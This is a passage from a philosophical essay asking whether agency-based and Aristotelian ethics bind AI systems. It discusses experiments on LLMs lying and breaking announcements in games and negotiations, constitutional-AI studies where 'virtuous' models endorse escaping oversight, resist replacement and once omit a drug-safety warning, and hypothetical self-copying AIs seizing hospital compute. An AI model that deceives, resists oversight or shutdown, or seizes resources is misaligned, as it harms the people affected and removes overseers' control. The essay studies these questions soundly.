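Monti argues that a person who makes the three claims draws on her relations to the physical world, to a community and to her own inner states. A language model derives its text from claims that other people made and, on Monti's view, has no such relations of its own. Monti also argues that communicative agents can question the norms they follow and change what they do in light of reasons, whereas a chatbot can't contest or revise its developers' ban on certain words. Monti therefore calls these systems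 "linguistic machines". A conversation with one may convince a user of something, but it can't convince the machine.

The first part is less persuasive for systems that act. A trading system that reads a warehouse sensor before it reports its stock can check, to some extent, whether the report is true. Sincerity also depends partly on whether a speaker's conduct fits what it says, as Monti accepts, and outsiders can measure that. The second part is harder to answer. A model can write objections to a banned word, and many employees can't change their employer's rules either. But whether the model treats its own objections as reasons is the same open question as whether it is a reflective agent.

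If Monti is right, the presuppositions of argument don't bind current models, and a model that lies breaks no commitment it has made. Even if he is wrong, models may ignore the presuppositions that bind them. Either way, a customer deciding whether to believe a model needs evidence about its behavior.

### How often models say one thing and do another

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), nine models played six games from economics in groups of three to five. In one game, each player has five tokens and decides how many to put into a pool. The pool grows by half, and the players share it equally. If five players all announce that they will contribute everything, and do, each ends up with 7.5 tokens. If one of them secretly contributes nothing, that player ends up with 11 tokens and the others with 6 each.

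The models knew what everyone had announced and were instructed to maximize their own payout. On average, they departed from their announced action in 56.6% of cases. The rates ranged from 29% for the smaller of two Qwen models to 68% for Gemini 3 Flash.

Some of these broken promises were harmless, as when two players promise to do a job that needs only one and one of them backs out. When a model could gain without hurting the group, it did so 73% of the time, compared with 38% when its gain came at the group's expense. That looks like some concern for others, but the two kinds of opportunity mostly arose in different games, so other differences between the games might explain the gap.

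Shi and colleagues also assigned the announcements, so no model chose to promise anything. This makes the overall rate weaker evidence about promises that a model makes itself. Most of the models' explanations for 20,428 departures showed little or no awareness of breaking a promise. The prompt asked for only brief reasoning, though, so a model could have considered the promise without mentioning it.

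In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026), twenty agents, all running on gpt-5-mini, built up industry and armies for up to 40 turns while drawing on a shared environment. If the environment ran out, everyone lost. Each turn, an agent could tell its neighbors whom it planned to attack next, if anyone, and it chose what to declare. These declarations turned out false 44% of the time when agents were given no permission to lie, and 65% of the time when they were given explicit permission.

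Few of the false declarations were betrayals, in which an agent promised peace and then attacked. Those made up only about 0.4% to 2% of declarations. Agents mostly threatened attacks that they didn't carry out, or named one target and attacked another. The experiment counted every mismatch as a lie, even though an agent might have meant its threat and then changed its mind when it saw the neighbor's army grow. So 44% is probably too high an estimate of deliberate lying.

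### What competition does to honesty

In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had agents compete for contracts in 50 invented business scenarios. Each bidder had a private profile listing its real abilities, costs and schedule. GPT-4o played the client and saw only what the bidders said. In a separate role as auditor, it saw the profiles and counted false claims. After a session, an agent reviewed what had happened and rewrote its strategy.

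Before any rewriting, when their instructions didn't mention deception, the six models already made at least one false claim in 84% to 94% of sessions, depending on the model. Afterward the range was 90% to 98%. The share of turns that contained a falsehood also rose for every model. For GPT-5 it rose from 64% to 78%, and the share of contracts it won rose from 6% to 48%.

Ying and colleagues conclude that deception is an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning one that rivals can't displace once it is common. The experiment doesn't show this, because the agents rewrote their strategies only once and the winners left no descendants. The new strategies may also have won contracts for reasons other than lying.

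The success of agents that aimed for honest strategies is weak evidence of how honest bidders would do. Some of these agents won often, and the Gemini agents won every contract. But the Gemini and Kimi agents in this group made 5.3 to 5.4 deceptive claims per session, compared with about 3.7 for agents without guidance toward honest strategies, and they did so in fewer turns.

*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that pressure for profit reduces honesty. A buyer and a seller, each with a private price limit, bargained for up to six rounds over an everyday item, such as a kilogram of rice. If the buyer would pay up to $2.00 and the seller would accept as little as $1.00, there was $1.00 to divide. In some trials, one side knew both limits and the other knew only a range. A language model rated the informed side's honesty from 0 (outright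 lies) to 4 (helpful even against its own interest), with 2 for withholding information without lying.

Across five untrained models, average honesty scores for the informed side ranged from 1.01 to 1.26, which mostly reflects statements that were misleading but not outright lies. The informed side did worse than the uninformed side, which game theory wouldn't lead us to expect. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 played both an informed seller and an uninformed buyer, the buyer got about 70% of the gain. These results don't establish whether misleading the other side helped or hurt, because the experiment didn't compare misleading sellers with honest ones in the same position, and honest sellers might have done even worse.

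The researchers then trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, to increase its own share of the gain. The reward did not measure honesty. Trained buyers pushed the price down by about 45% of the amount at stake, and their honesty score fell by 0.35. Trained sellers pushed it up by 35% to 47%, and their honesty score fell by as much as 0.72. In one version, the average price was above the buyer's limit, so the untrained buyer lost money on average by trading. When the researchers trained one model to play both roles against itself, the two sides reached fewer deals and together gained less than before.

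This is training within one model's lifetime, not selection among lineages, but owners who copied whichever trading system earned the most would presumably have a similar effect. All of these systems used language fluently, so fluency doesn't ensure that a system obeys the norms that Apel and Habermas found in language use. Apel could fairly reply that he never said it would, since a norm can bind a speaker who breaks it.

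Reputation had a more encouraging effect in the game that Bhandary and colleagues studied. In some runs, agents could see how truthful each neighbor had been. They lied about as often as before, but they were less likely to attack after promising peace, so reputation seems to have discouraged the most damaging kind of lie. The share of runs that ended with the environment exhausted fell from 13% to zero. Permission to lie also raised the survival rate, even though agents with that permission attacked more. These results come from one model in one game, so they may not carry over to real markets.

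### Whether lying depends on honest speech

Habermas would not regard frequent lying as a refutation, because he held that strategic speech is parasitic on speech that aims at understanding. A false promise works because the hearer takes it for a real one, so the liar relies on a practice in which promises are usually sincere. The bargaining experiment fits this description. Uninformed agents facing an informed one averaged between 2.25 and 2.69 on a credulity scale where 2 means weighing claims critically. They were somewhat trusting, and the informed agents tried to use that trust.

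Most commentators think that Habermas's own argument for this dependence fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that his definitions already tie the basic function of a speech act to reaching agreement, which comes close to assuming what he wants to prove. Uwe Steinhoff argues that the dependence runs the other way and that communicative rationality reduces to instrumental rationality. But Heath thinks that instrumental reasoning can't explain how language works, which would support Habermas's conclusion with a different argument.

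A simple calculation supports a more modest version. Suppose a buyer gains $100,000 by relying on a promise that the seller keeps, and loses $300,000 by relying on one that the seller breaks. Relying on promises is profitable on average only if sellers keep more than three quarters of them. Liars can profit from the trust that honest sellers create while the share of kept promises stays above that level, but if it falls below, buyers ignore promises and a false one earns nothing. So competition can favor lying only while it is rare enough for buyers to keep relying on promises, provided that buyers learn how often sellers lie and can do without the deal.

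This gives buyers and honest sellers a reason to protect trust, but it doesn't give a successful liar a reason to stop. Similarly, cuckoos depend on other birds to raise their young and would die out if every bird did as they do, but that doesn't make it a mistake for a cuckoo to lay its egg in a warbler's nest.

Machines may also need less trust than people do. Traders can demand deposits or keep public records, and Bostrom suggested that audits could replace displays that use up resources to prove what an agent is like. A buyer with a sensor in the warehouse can check how much copper is there without believing the seller, but it still has to believe whoever maintains the sensor. Some sincere speech would therefore probably survive, but perhaps only between the buyer and its auditor.

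## Natural goodness when selection sets the form of life

Aristotelians in ethics derive moral norms from the kind of living thing an agent is, rather than from agency or argument as such, so a norm can hold for every human being without holding for every agent. They start from judgments about how members of a species live. A common cuckoo that lays its egg in a warbler's nest, for example, is doing what cuckoos do, while one that dropped its eggs on bare ground would be defective. Philippa Foot developed the best-known version of this view in *Natural Goodness* (2001), building on the work of her student Michael Thompson.

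### From wolves to promises

Thompson noticed that people describe living things in an unusual kind of sentence, such as "the wolf hunts in packs". These sentences describe a kind of creature, which he calls a life form, rather than any particular wolf, and they aren't statistical claims. Millum (2006), in *Natural Goodness and Natural Evil*, gives the example that human beings have 32 teeth, though many adults don't. Lockhart and Lott (2024), in *Are life forms real?*, add that "the nine-banded armadillo has four legs" would still be true if injury and disease had left most armadillos with three. Each three-legged armadillo would be missing a leg, so a judgment about the life form, together with a fact about one animal, can show that the animal has a natural defect.

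Foot saw that this counts too many things as defects. The blue tit has a blue patch on its head, but a blue tit without one may live perfectly well. She therefore counts only features that play a part in the life of the kind, which for plants and animals means helping them maintain themselves or reproduce. She judges a feature by its general role, so swiftness is good in deer even if the swiftest deer runs into a trap.

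A defect doesn't have to harm the animal that has it. On Foot's view, as Levy (2009) explains, there is something wrong with a wolf that eats from the kill without joining the hunt, even if it is the best-fed wolf in the pack. The same is true of a honeybee that doesn't dance.

Humans depend on one another too, and Foot argues that they need some way of getting each other to do things. Promising meets this need, so keeping promises is part of how humans live well, much as joining the hunt is for wolves. Someone who breaks his promises whenever doing so benefits him has a defect of the will. Rosalind Hursthouse made the standard more explicit in *On Virtue Ethics* (1999) by listing four ends we use to evaluate social animals: individual survival, the continuance of the species, characteristic enjoyment and freedom from pain, and the good functioning of the group.

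Foot also gives an unusual answer to the question of authority. In 1972 she had compared morality with etiquette, whose rules apply even to people who don't care about them but give those people no reason to obey. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018), she later decided that philosophers should make a theory of rationality fit our judgments about good human willing, instead of settling on the theory first and then asking whether moral action fits it. One of her examples is a farm boy from the Sudetenland who chose execution over service in the SS. She thought that if a theory makes his choice look irrational, that counts against the theory.

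On Foot's view, a human Caligula can be coherent and efficient and still reason badly, because he doesn't reason as a human being should. Allen can't stop being human either, though Enoch could still ask why Allen should care about being a good human. Foot avoids the thin-basis problem because she doesn't claim to derive morality from what all agents share. But her theory implies nothing about other kinds of agents until someone describes how they live.

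### What selection builds

Foot needs to distinguish a trait's function from its other effects. The heart pumps blood and makes a noise, but only pumping is its function. William FitzPatrick argues in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Biology and Appeals to Natural Teleology in Ethics* that it is hard to draw this distinction non-arbitrarily without asking which effects explain why selection favored the trait. But selection favors whatever spreads copies of the underlying genes better than rival versions do, which often but not always promotes an animal's welfare. So if FitzPatrick is right, organisms are organized for passing on genes rather than for flourishing.

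Ugly behavior can count as good by the standard described so far. Male lions that take over a pride often kill the cubs, which makes the mothers fertile again sooner. A newly hatched cuckoo pushes its host warbler's eggs out of the nest. Some female fireflies imitate the mating signals of other species and eat the males that respond. A lion that spared the cubs, or a cuckoo chick that shared the nest, would be defective by this standard.

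Millum applies the point to people. Deer could be faster, but longer legs and less fat would have drawbacks, so selection favors an intermediate speed. He thinks honesty works the same way. Nobody trusts people who never keep their promises, while people who always keep them miss out on the gains from cheating. A well-functioning human would therefore keep promises to friends and business partners, but break them with strangers or when nobody will find out. This is close to the copper trader's policy of honoring promises only to firms that can retaliate.

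Millum doesn't recommend this policy, and he concludes that calling someone well-functioning and calling someone good are different kinds of judgment. His sketch may overestimate how finely selection has tuned honesty, since a person who is simply honest saves the effort of calculating and is easier to trust. But he needs only the weaker claim that perfect virtue is unlikely to be the optimum, and that claim is hard to deny.

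### Whether a life form is an evolutionary concept

One reply is that Foot and Thompson weren't talking about evolution. According to *The Grammar of Goodness in Foot’s Ethical Naturalism*, they use "species" and "life form" in the everyday sense and make a claim only about the structure of moral evaluation. Lockhart and Lott think that this concedes too much, because it treats life forms as a folk notion that scientists could do without. They use an argument of Thompson's to show that biologists need the notion too:

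1. To see something as alive is to see it as doing things such as digesting or reproducing.
2. Physics and chemistry alone don't settle which of these things it is doing. For example, cell division is reproduction in an amoeba, but in a horse it helps to maintain the body.
3. So to see something as alive, we need some idea of what kind of thing it is and how that kind lives.

This is a plausible argument for keeping life forms, but it doesn't make the behavior they count as good any kinder. "The male lion kills the cubs of a pride he takes over" would fit in a nature documentary as well as "the wolf hunts in packs" does. It also passes Foot's test, because the killing plays a part in reproduction. The objection can be made without mentioning genes or natural selection, so it holds even if "life form" isn't an evolutionary concept.

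Parisa Moosavi, who observes that neo-Aristotelians rarely consult biology, has defended Foot in a different way. FitzPatrick mentions her account of biological function, which is based on the organism's flourishing rather than the spread of its genes. This would help with traits that benefit genes at the organism's expense, but not with the warbler's case, because the cuckoo chick flourishes by getting all the food.

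### Letting reason judge

A better reply is that humans, unlike lions, can ask whether to do what comes naturally to them. Foot thinks that reason brings a "sea change" in how we evaluate a species, because humans act on a conception of what is good. For example, she thinks being unable to have children is a defect in a human being, but choosing not to have them isn't, because "human good is not the same as plant or animal good". In the same way, people could recognize a tendency to cheat strangers as natural and still reject it.

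But they need a standard for rejecting it. Jordan discusses Scott Woodcock's argument that Foot's natural norms either have morally objectionable results or rely on a standard that isn't natural. Jordan accepts that the standard doesn't come from what is empirically typical of humans, but denies that this is a serious weakness.

If the standard came from reasoning as such, Foot's view would become a form of constitutivism and have the same problems, since a cheat can be coherent and effective. Foot's defenders avoid this by making practical rationality relative to the species, so that human reasoning is defective if it ignores what humans need. The view then has more content than a minimal constitutivism, because humans need care in childhood, trust and company.

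But facts about what humans need don't determine how much weight a person should give to a stranger's needs. Foot's defenders can answer that people already have a partly moral understanding of a good human life. Micah Lott takes her view to imply that ethics doesn't reduce to a non-ethical subject such as biology. That may well be true, but then Foot's case for moral norms depends mostly on that moral understanding. Cohen's Mafioso also has a picture of the good human life, centered on strength and honor, and a description of the human life form that left out moral judgments wouldn't show that he is wrong.

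So the appeal to reason doesn't quite return the view to constitutivism. On this theory, agents use reason to ask what they should do, but much of the answer still depends on what their species needs. This is a problem if another species has very different needs.

### A lineage that lives by copying itself

Imagine a lineage of AI systems, the copiers, that nobody owns. A copier does programming jobs for pay, rents computing power with the money, and copies itself onto the new machines. Copiers also keep a shared list of companies that rent out machines cheaply. Competition has shaped the lineage over thousands of generations, and a patient observer could write its natural history, beginning with "the copier earns, rents and copies". Hursthouse's four ends would apply to it roughly as follows:

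| End | A copier that is doing well | A defective copier |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | Pays its rent and repairs its code | Lets its lease run out |
| Continuance of the kind | Turns spare computing power into copies | Stops copying to leave a hospital enough computing power |
| Enjoyment and freedom from pain | Irrelevant unless copiers can feel | Irrelevant unless copiers can feel |
| Good functioning of the group | Reports cheap machines honestly to other copiers | Uses the shared list and never adds to it |

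A flourishing copier has a steady income, sound code and many working copies. Its virtues would include thrift, honesty toward other copiers, and something like courage in moving to unfamiliar machines. A copier that uses the list without adding to it is like the free-riding wolf.

Theft could also be part of this form of life. Suppose a copier can run on machines it hasn't paid for, and gains ten copies if nobody notices but loses ninety if it is caught. Stealing then increases its number of copies on average whenever the chance of being caught is below 10%. A copier that steals when the chance is 20% is reckless, while one that refuses when the chance is 1% is too scrupulous and, by Millum's reasoning, defective in the same way as a deer that is too slow.

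Within the theory, humans could fault a particular copier for free riding or recklessness, but this would do little to help the hospital, because well-functioning copiers take its computing power too. Humans couldn't fault the copiers' whole way of life, because natural norms compare a member with its kind and don't rank one kind against another. The theory, like the pluralist view of agency, therefore doesn't count copiers as failed humans.

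A more promising objection is that the copiers depend on customers. If copiers can't earn money without human trust, keeping promises to humans may be part of how copiers live, for the same reason Foot gives for humans. This would protect people only while the dependence lasted, as with the helpful lineages in Lo and Zhao's model.

If copiers are reflective agents, someone could also ask them whether making more copies is worthwhile. A human can choose not to have children without being defective, so perhaps a copier could choose to stop copying. But it would need an idea of a copier's good other than copying, and nothing in copiers' natural history suggests one that includes concern for hospital patients.

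Foot's theory is much more useful for judging the humans involved. Someone who released the copiers for profit, or rented them machines that a hospital needed, would show a lack of justice and charity. Human virtue could also require people to shut the copiers down.

### Whether software can have a life form

A defender of Foot could reject the example because Foot holds that natural goodness belongs "only to living things themselves" and to their parts, characteristics and operations (quoted in *Foot's Grammar of Goodness*). A knife, by contrast, is good if it serves its users. Most current AI systems are like knives in this respect, since developers keep the ones that people find useful.

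The copiers are harder to dismiss, because they seem closer to Thompson's fern, which brings about its own growth, than to his trash heap, which gets bigger only because people throw things on it. Lockhart and Lott's example of cell division also has a parallel here. Duplicating a program is a backup in an office and reproduction among copiers, and we can't tell which it is without knowing how the system lives.

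This parallel doesn't prove that copiers are alive. The argument shows that anything we see as alive must have a life form, but something we can describe in those terms need not be alive. An engine isn't alive, yet a mechanic has to know the whole engine to understand what a valve is doing. Thompson denies that anyone can define life without using concepts that already involve it, so he offers no independent test to apply to the copiers. Their dependence on humans doesn't show that they aren't alive, since maize is alive and can hardly spread its seed without farmers.

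Ruth Millikan's account of function, which Millum prefers, applies whether or not copiers are alive. Roughly, a trait has a function if it exists because earlier copies of it had a certain effect, so the copiers' habit of sharing lists has one. Millum notes that claims about such functions are often hard to test in organisms because the original environment is gone. For software, a researcher with archived copiers could rerun the competition with and without the shared list. But the experiment would show only what helped copiers spread, which is why FitzPatrick thinks functions of this kind can't support ethics.

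Rapid change also makes it hard to tell which description of the copiers' life form is true. Tim Lewens objects to Thompson that it is unclear what makes one description of a life form true and a competing one false. Lockhart and Lott argue that Aristotelians can meet this objection for organisms. But suppose that a new version of the copiers puts false entries on the shared list and makes up 90% of the population within a year. Either most copiers now have a defect, just as most armadillos in a population might have a leg disease, or a new life form has appeared in which deceit is normal. We can't settle this by counting copiers, because judgments about life forms aren't statistical. If any trait that spreads becomes part of a new life form, no successful trait can be a defect, and natural goodness amounts to success in selection.

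### Training models on an Aristotelian constitution

Developers can try to train an Aristotelian character into a model instead of waiting for a lineage to acquire a good of its own. Two experiments from 2026 tried this with constitutional AI, in which a model criticizes and rewrites answers according to a written list of principles, the constitution, and researchers then train a model on the rewritten answers. The "virtuous agent" constitution draws on Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*. It requires the assistant to judge every instruction instead of simply obeying, and to refuse its own degradation. It also states that the AI's ultimate good is to exercise "rational assistance" excellently, so the researchers assigned the models a good rather than discovering one in how the models live.

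Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, compared this constitution with a consequentialist one, a Kantian one, and a "subordinate" one based on Aristotle's account of the natural slave. They trained a small model, Mistral-7B, on 1,000 examples for each constitution, half of them about safety. The virtuous version gave the fewest harmful answers and was the least willing to defer to authority. It also agreed with statements typical of virtue ethics, but the model already did so before this training. The constitution may therefore have added little, and the model may have picked up these attitudes from human writing.

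The researchers also trained versions on safety examples from a single category, either harassment or illegal acts. All became much safer overall, with harmful answers falling by at least about 56 percentage points. After training on harassment alone, however, the consequentialist version was safer than the virtuous one. The ranking could change again with other categories or larger models.

The other experiment asked what a virtuous model does when humans want to control it. Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026), in *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk*, compared the virtuous and subordinate constitutions with a generic "helpful and harmless" one. They asked the models whether they would endorse 779 statements about matters such as gaining power, improving themselves and escaping human monitoring. They also gave the models 240 requests for harmful help. These are the results for Mistral-7B after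 training that covered both general safety and the topics of the statements:

| Constitution | Risky answers to the statements | Harmful answers to the requests |
|---|---|---|
| Virtuous | 53.5% | 9.6% |
| Generic | 37.1% | 15.8% |
| Subordinate | 15.4% | 22.5% |

The difference between the virtuous and subordinate models is large and appeared in every version of the test, but the difference between the virtuous and generic models is less certain. When the training covered only general safety, the rates of risky answers were 48.8% and 44.2%, which isn't a statistically significant difference. Further training on virtuous examples raised a generic model's rate from 32.3% to 52.9%, while more generic training raised it only to 36.6%. But under a different method of classifying the answers, the rate rose from 45.8% to 54.8% with virtuous examples and to 51.1% with generic ones.

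The virtuous model in the table gave risky answers about independence from oversight 65% of the time, compared with 18% for the generic model, but it wasn't significantly more inclined to seek power or wealth. This fits a constitution that emphasizes judgment and self-respect. It differs greatly from the copiers' pursuit of computing power, though a very capable system that resisted oversight could be dangerous whatever its goals. Del Pinal and colleagues accept that their measure doesn't reveal a model's ultimate goals and that virtuous AIs might decide to let humans flourish, but they worry that humans would no longer fully control that decision.

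They also tested larger models in simulated workplaces. Virtuous models based on Qwen3.5-35B resisted being replaced or restricted more than subordinate ones did. The scoring counted both blackmail and asking the company to reconsider as acting against its decision, so some of this resistance may be what we would want from a conscientious employee. When an employer ordered something unlawful or unsafe, the virtuous models behaved better overall, but not always. In one case, a drug company's chief medical officer had warned that about 3% of patients might suffer a serious reaction. The virtuous model released the drug anyway and left the warning out of the material it sent to the medical staff. In its private notes, it called the situation an ethical dilemma, then reasoned that its primary role was to assist the executive in charge.

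Neither experiment involved selection among models. But a firm that wanted its system to carry out orders, and to be replaceable without it arguing, would have two reasons to copy the subordinate model. If most firms did this, a virtuous character could disappear from the lineage no matter how well it had served patients.

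## Whether agency-based morality protects animals and weak humans

Suppose the copiers accepted that they had to respect every reflective agent. They could still take computing power from a hospital's nursery, because newborn babies don't deliberate about reasons. Neither do lambs or people with very severe dementia, so if only agents have moral standing, all of them may lack it. Adult humans could be at risk too. Agents far more capable than people might decide that human deliberation is too crude to count, and treat us much as we treat sheep.

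### Kant's indirect duties

Kant thought that only rational beings are ends in themselves, whom others may not use merely as means. He used "rationality" to mean the ability to ask whether one's reasons are good, which is different from being clever. Korsgaard (2012), in *A Kantian Case for Animal Rights*, quotes Kant's story of how humans discovered their special status. In the story, a man tells a sheep that nature gave it a pelt for his use, and takes the pelt.

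Kant thought that people have duties regarding animals, but that they owe these duties to themselves and not to the animals. Philosophers call such duties indirect. He allowed people to kill animals quickly and to work them within their strength, but he condemned agonizing experiments done for mere speculation, and he approved of gratitude to an old horse or dog for its service. He argued that cruelty dulls our sympathy with suffering, and that we need that sympathy to treat other people well.

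Robert Nozick objected that, on Kant's view, a person who kept the line between humans and animals clearly in mind could be as cruel to animals as he liked. Birch (2019), in *The place of animals in Kantian ethics*, replies on Kant's behalf that this person would still be failing to cultivate his sympathy. Birch's own objection, which is harder to answer, is that Kant's duties regarding animals depend on which acts happen to erode human empathy, so people who can't develop empathy would do nothing wrong by torturing a dog. An AI system without sympathy would be in the same position. A system that had sympathy only for its own kind, in a part of its code that experience couldn't change, could also be cruel to humans without dulling that sympathy.

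### Korsgaard on animals as ends

In *Fellow Creatures* (2018), Korsgaard tries to extend Kant's own argument to animals. Korsgaard (2022), in *Précis of fellow creatures*, explains that the book treats value as "tethered", meaning that whatever is good must be good for someone. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. A rational agent can't pursue an end without taking it to be good absolutely, so that everyone has some reason to promote it.
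2. We have no insight into values that exist independently of anyone's interests. Most of our ends are simply things that are good for us.
3. So in pursuing them, we treat what is good for us as good absolutely, and thereby claim to be ends in ourselves.
4. Our only ground for this claim is that things can be good or bad for us.
5. Things can be good or bad for other animals too.
6. So consistency requires us to treat animals as ends in themselves.

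Korsgaard gives the example of someone who wants to grow vegetables and decides that a garden is worth having. If you ask why the garden is good absolutely, the gardener can say only that it is good for her.

Animals can't take part in making moral laws, but Korsgaard thinks the laws can still protect them. She distinguishes an active sense of "end in itself", which applies to beings that can legislate for themselves and others, from a passive sense, which applies to beings whose good is worth pursuing. Animals are ends only in the passive sense. Nico Müller (2022), in *Korsgaard's Duties towards Animals*, argues that she still accepts Kant's view that direct duties require mutual constraint, so what she calls duties *towards* animals are still only duties *regarding* them. Either kind of duty would protect a sheep equally well, provided that it didn't depend on anyone's psychology.

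If the argument works, it protects weak humans very well. Things can go well or badly for babies and people with dementia, so the passive sense covers them. Korsgaard adds that a baby is a human being at an early stage of life, not a separate kind of being. She also denies that anyone can rank creatures by importance, because there is no point of view from which one creature's good matters more than another's. A dog's life is no worse for lacking the music and science that humans can enjoy. By the same reasoning, enjoying things that no human could understand wouldn't give an AI system priority over humans.

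### Whether the argument needs a premise about feeling

Step 4 introduces feelings, and it doesn't seem to follow from agency. Korsgaard defends it by pointing out that we value food, comfort and freedom from pain as animals. Birch answers that an agent can value all of these because they keep it able to reason. Sex for pleasure is harder to explain this way, but many rational people, including Kant, have seen no good in it. Vulcans, the unemotional aliens of *Star Trek*, would still be capable of rational action. Korsgaard needs to show that we must value ourselves as feeling creatures, but she shows only that we can and often do.

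Chignell (2020), in a review of *Fellow Creatures*, suggests that a person might treat their own good as part of the common good because it is *theirs*, not merely because it is somebody's. Alternatively, moral standing might come from the ability to treat one's good as absolute, an ability dogs lack.

Korsgaard replies to people who say they value their animal nature only as the nature of a rational being. She asks them to imagine that they are about to lose their reason and can decide now whether someone will torture them afterward. She thinks that anyone who says the torture shouldn't matter is lying or self-deceived. Kahn (2023), in *Korsgaard's Expanded Regress Argument*, disagrees because only a handful of his students say they should fear being tortured after their memories are erased. This is weak evidence, since students may say brave things in class, and Kahn accepts that losing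 one's memories is different from losing one's reason. But he also observes that people care what happens to their own corpses without thinking that corpses in general are ends in themselves. Someone could similarly dread the torture because he would be the animal in pain.

The argument also assumes that reasons are public, as Korsgaard's derivation of morality does. Korsgaard acknowledges this in her paper on animal rights. Godfrey-Smith (2021) objects to this assumption in *Further Thoughts on Fellow Creatures*. The copper trader could treat a sheep's interests just as it treats its rival's.

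An agent without feelings is the hardest case. Seth Lazar and his collaborators have argued that it will soon be possible to design AI agents that aren't sentient but count as persons on a political conception of personhood, though they allow that this may be a reason to revise the conception. Suppose the copper trader is such an agent. On Korsgaard's theory, only conscious beings have a final good, so nothing is good or bad for the trader in the relevant sense, and it can't reach step 4 from its own case. If it generalized from having a goal instead, it would conclude that goals matter, and then a thermostat would count as well as the deer.

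If Korsgaard is right that rational agents must take their ends to be good, and that nothing is good unless it is good for some conscious being, then a trader without feelings could find its ends worthwhile only if they were good for someone else, most obviously humans or animals. This would be strong protection, but it depends on step 1, which Birch doubts even for people. He thinks he could decide to eat a cake while regarding this as bad, and be no less rational. A trader could likewise accept that it isn't rational in Korsgaard's demanding sense and go on trading.

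So the case for protecting animals needs the separate premise that a being's good counts because the being can feel. This premise is very plausible, and utilitarians accept it without trying to derive it from agency.

### Rights in proportion to capacity

Gewirth derived rights to freedom and well-being from what every agent needs. Young children, people with severe cognitive disabilities and many animals have only some of the capacities required for agency, so he tried to cover them with a principle of proportionality. Under this principle, if a quality justifies having a right and comes in relevant degrees, a being with less of the quality has less of the right.

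This principle seems to rank beings by their capacity for agency. Suppose that agency requires 100 units of capacity, and that a dog has 30, an adult human 150 and a superior AI system 15,000. If the principle sets no upper limit, the AI system has a hundred times as much of the right as the human.

Beyleveld and Pattinson (2000), in *Precautionary Reason as a Link to Moral Action*, explain why Gewirth's theory limits how far rights increase with capacity. An agent claims its rights simply because it is an agent, so 100 units are enough for full rights. Further capacity adds nothing, just as a sixty-year-old doesn't get more votes than a twenty-year-old. The human and the AI system therefore have equal rights, while the dog has 30% of them.

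Ranking is still possible below the limit, so a person with severe cognitive disabilities could rank below a chimpanzee, and a newborn baby below an adult pig. Some philosophers accept unequal rights. Moore (2002) argues in *The Unequal Case for Animal Rights* that equal rights for moral agents and other moral patients would have unacceptable consequences. But a superior population could use the same theory against adult humans if it could justify a more demanding standard of agency.

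Beyleveld and Pattinson also deny that partial agents can have these rights at all. They argue that agents claim the rights as means to their own purposes and so can waive them, but a dog can't waive anything. Partly meeting the requirements for a right doesn't give someone part of the right, just as passing half of a driving test doesn't entitle someone to drive at half speed.

### The benefit of the doubt

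Beyleveld and Pattinson argue that uncertainty about who is an agent requires us to protect partial agents. An agent knows directly that it is an agent, but it can only observe how others behave, and a mindless automaton might behave the same way. Mistaking an automaton for an agent would lead it to restrict its own freedom unnecessarily, but mistaking an agent for an automaton would lead it to deny that agent's rights, which Gewirth's principle never permits. So it must treat anything that behaves like an agent as an agent.

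Beings that show only some signs of agency might also be agents that can't display it. Agents owe them protection, though not rights, in proportion to how strong the signs are. Beyleveld and Pattinson, in *Defending Moral Precaution as a Solution to the Problem of Other Minds*, distinguish four levels:

- Beings that clearly behave like agents, such as ordinary adults and the androids in *Blade Runner*.
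- Uncertain cases, such as young children, dolphins, whales and apes.
- Beings with some of the relevant capacities, such as dogs, pigs, earthworms, plants and some computers.
- Beings with none, such as rocks.

They leave newborn babies out of this ranking because it is unclear where to place them, but treat a being's potential to develop an agent's behavior as further evidence.

This precaution protects adult humans well. On this view, no observation could prove that a person wasn't an agent, even if a superior AI system mapped every neuron in her brain. However, precaution only governs how an agent applies a principle that already binds it. If Gewirth can't derive rights from needs, the agent has no violation to guard against.

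The account also implies that torturing a dog is wrong because the dog might be an agent without our knowing it. This is a strange explanation, since the obvious reason is that torture hurts the dog.

Søren Holm and John Coggon object that the interests of possible agents will always give way to those of apparent ones. Beyleveld and Pattinson accept this when both have the same interest, as when a woman and a chimpanzee both need the last dose of a drug to survive. When the interests differ, they multiply the importance of each interest by the status of the being that has it, so a chimpanzee's life could outweigh a person's convenience. They admit that nobody has precise values for either number, and that the two scales may not be comparable. In that case, they leave the decision to the good-faith judgment of people with the authority to make it.

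### Advocates for those who can't argue

Discourse ethics ties the validity of norms to what participants in an argument could accept, so it seems unlikely to protect animals, which can't take part in arguments. Apel suggested that humans could act as "good advocates of the interests of animals". The organization Animal Ethics similarly holds that when a decision affects those who can't represent their own interests, someone else should represent them.

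Krebs (1997), in *Discourse Ethics and Nature*, doubts that advocates add anything to moral discussion. Someone who represents factory-farmed chickens observes that they are in pain and judges that this is wrong. The chickens haven't heard anyone's arguments or rejected a norm, so she could have reached the same conclusion alone. Discourse ethics requires real discussion so that people don't decide what is good for others, but an advocate has to decide this for those she represents.

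Advocates can still be useful in practice. They can bring up facts that others would rather ignore, and opponents can question their claims about what chickens need. But participants will appoint advocates for chickens and listen to them only if they already think that chickens matter.

Habermas proposed that people have something like moral duties to domestic animals because people and these animals communicate, though not as equals. Krebs asks why the ability to communicate should decide whose suffering counts. *Habermas on Nature* (2016) finds a more generous view in his work, on which nonhumans would get moral consideration because they can communicate, even though they can't take part in discourse. Fish in a remote river would presumably still get little consideration.

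Adult humans can speak for themselves, at least when they can follow the discussion. If superior AI systems settled their norms through arguments too long or too fast for any human to follow, people would need advocates too, and the only competent advocates might be AI systems, the other party to the discussion.

### A valley that a superior population wants

Suppose a superior AI population wants a valley for solar panels and computing centers. The valley is home to 2,000 people, including babies and people with severe cognitive disabilities, and to deer, wolves and trout. The AI population could build elsewhere at 10% greater cost. It needs nothing from the residents, and they can't stop it.

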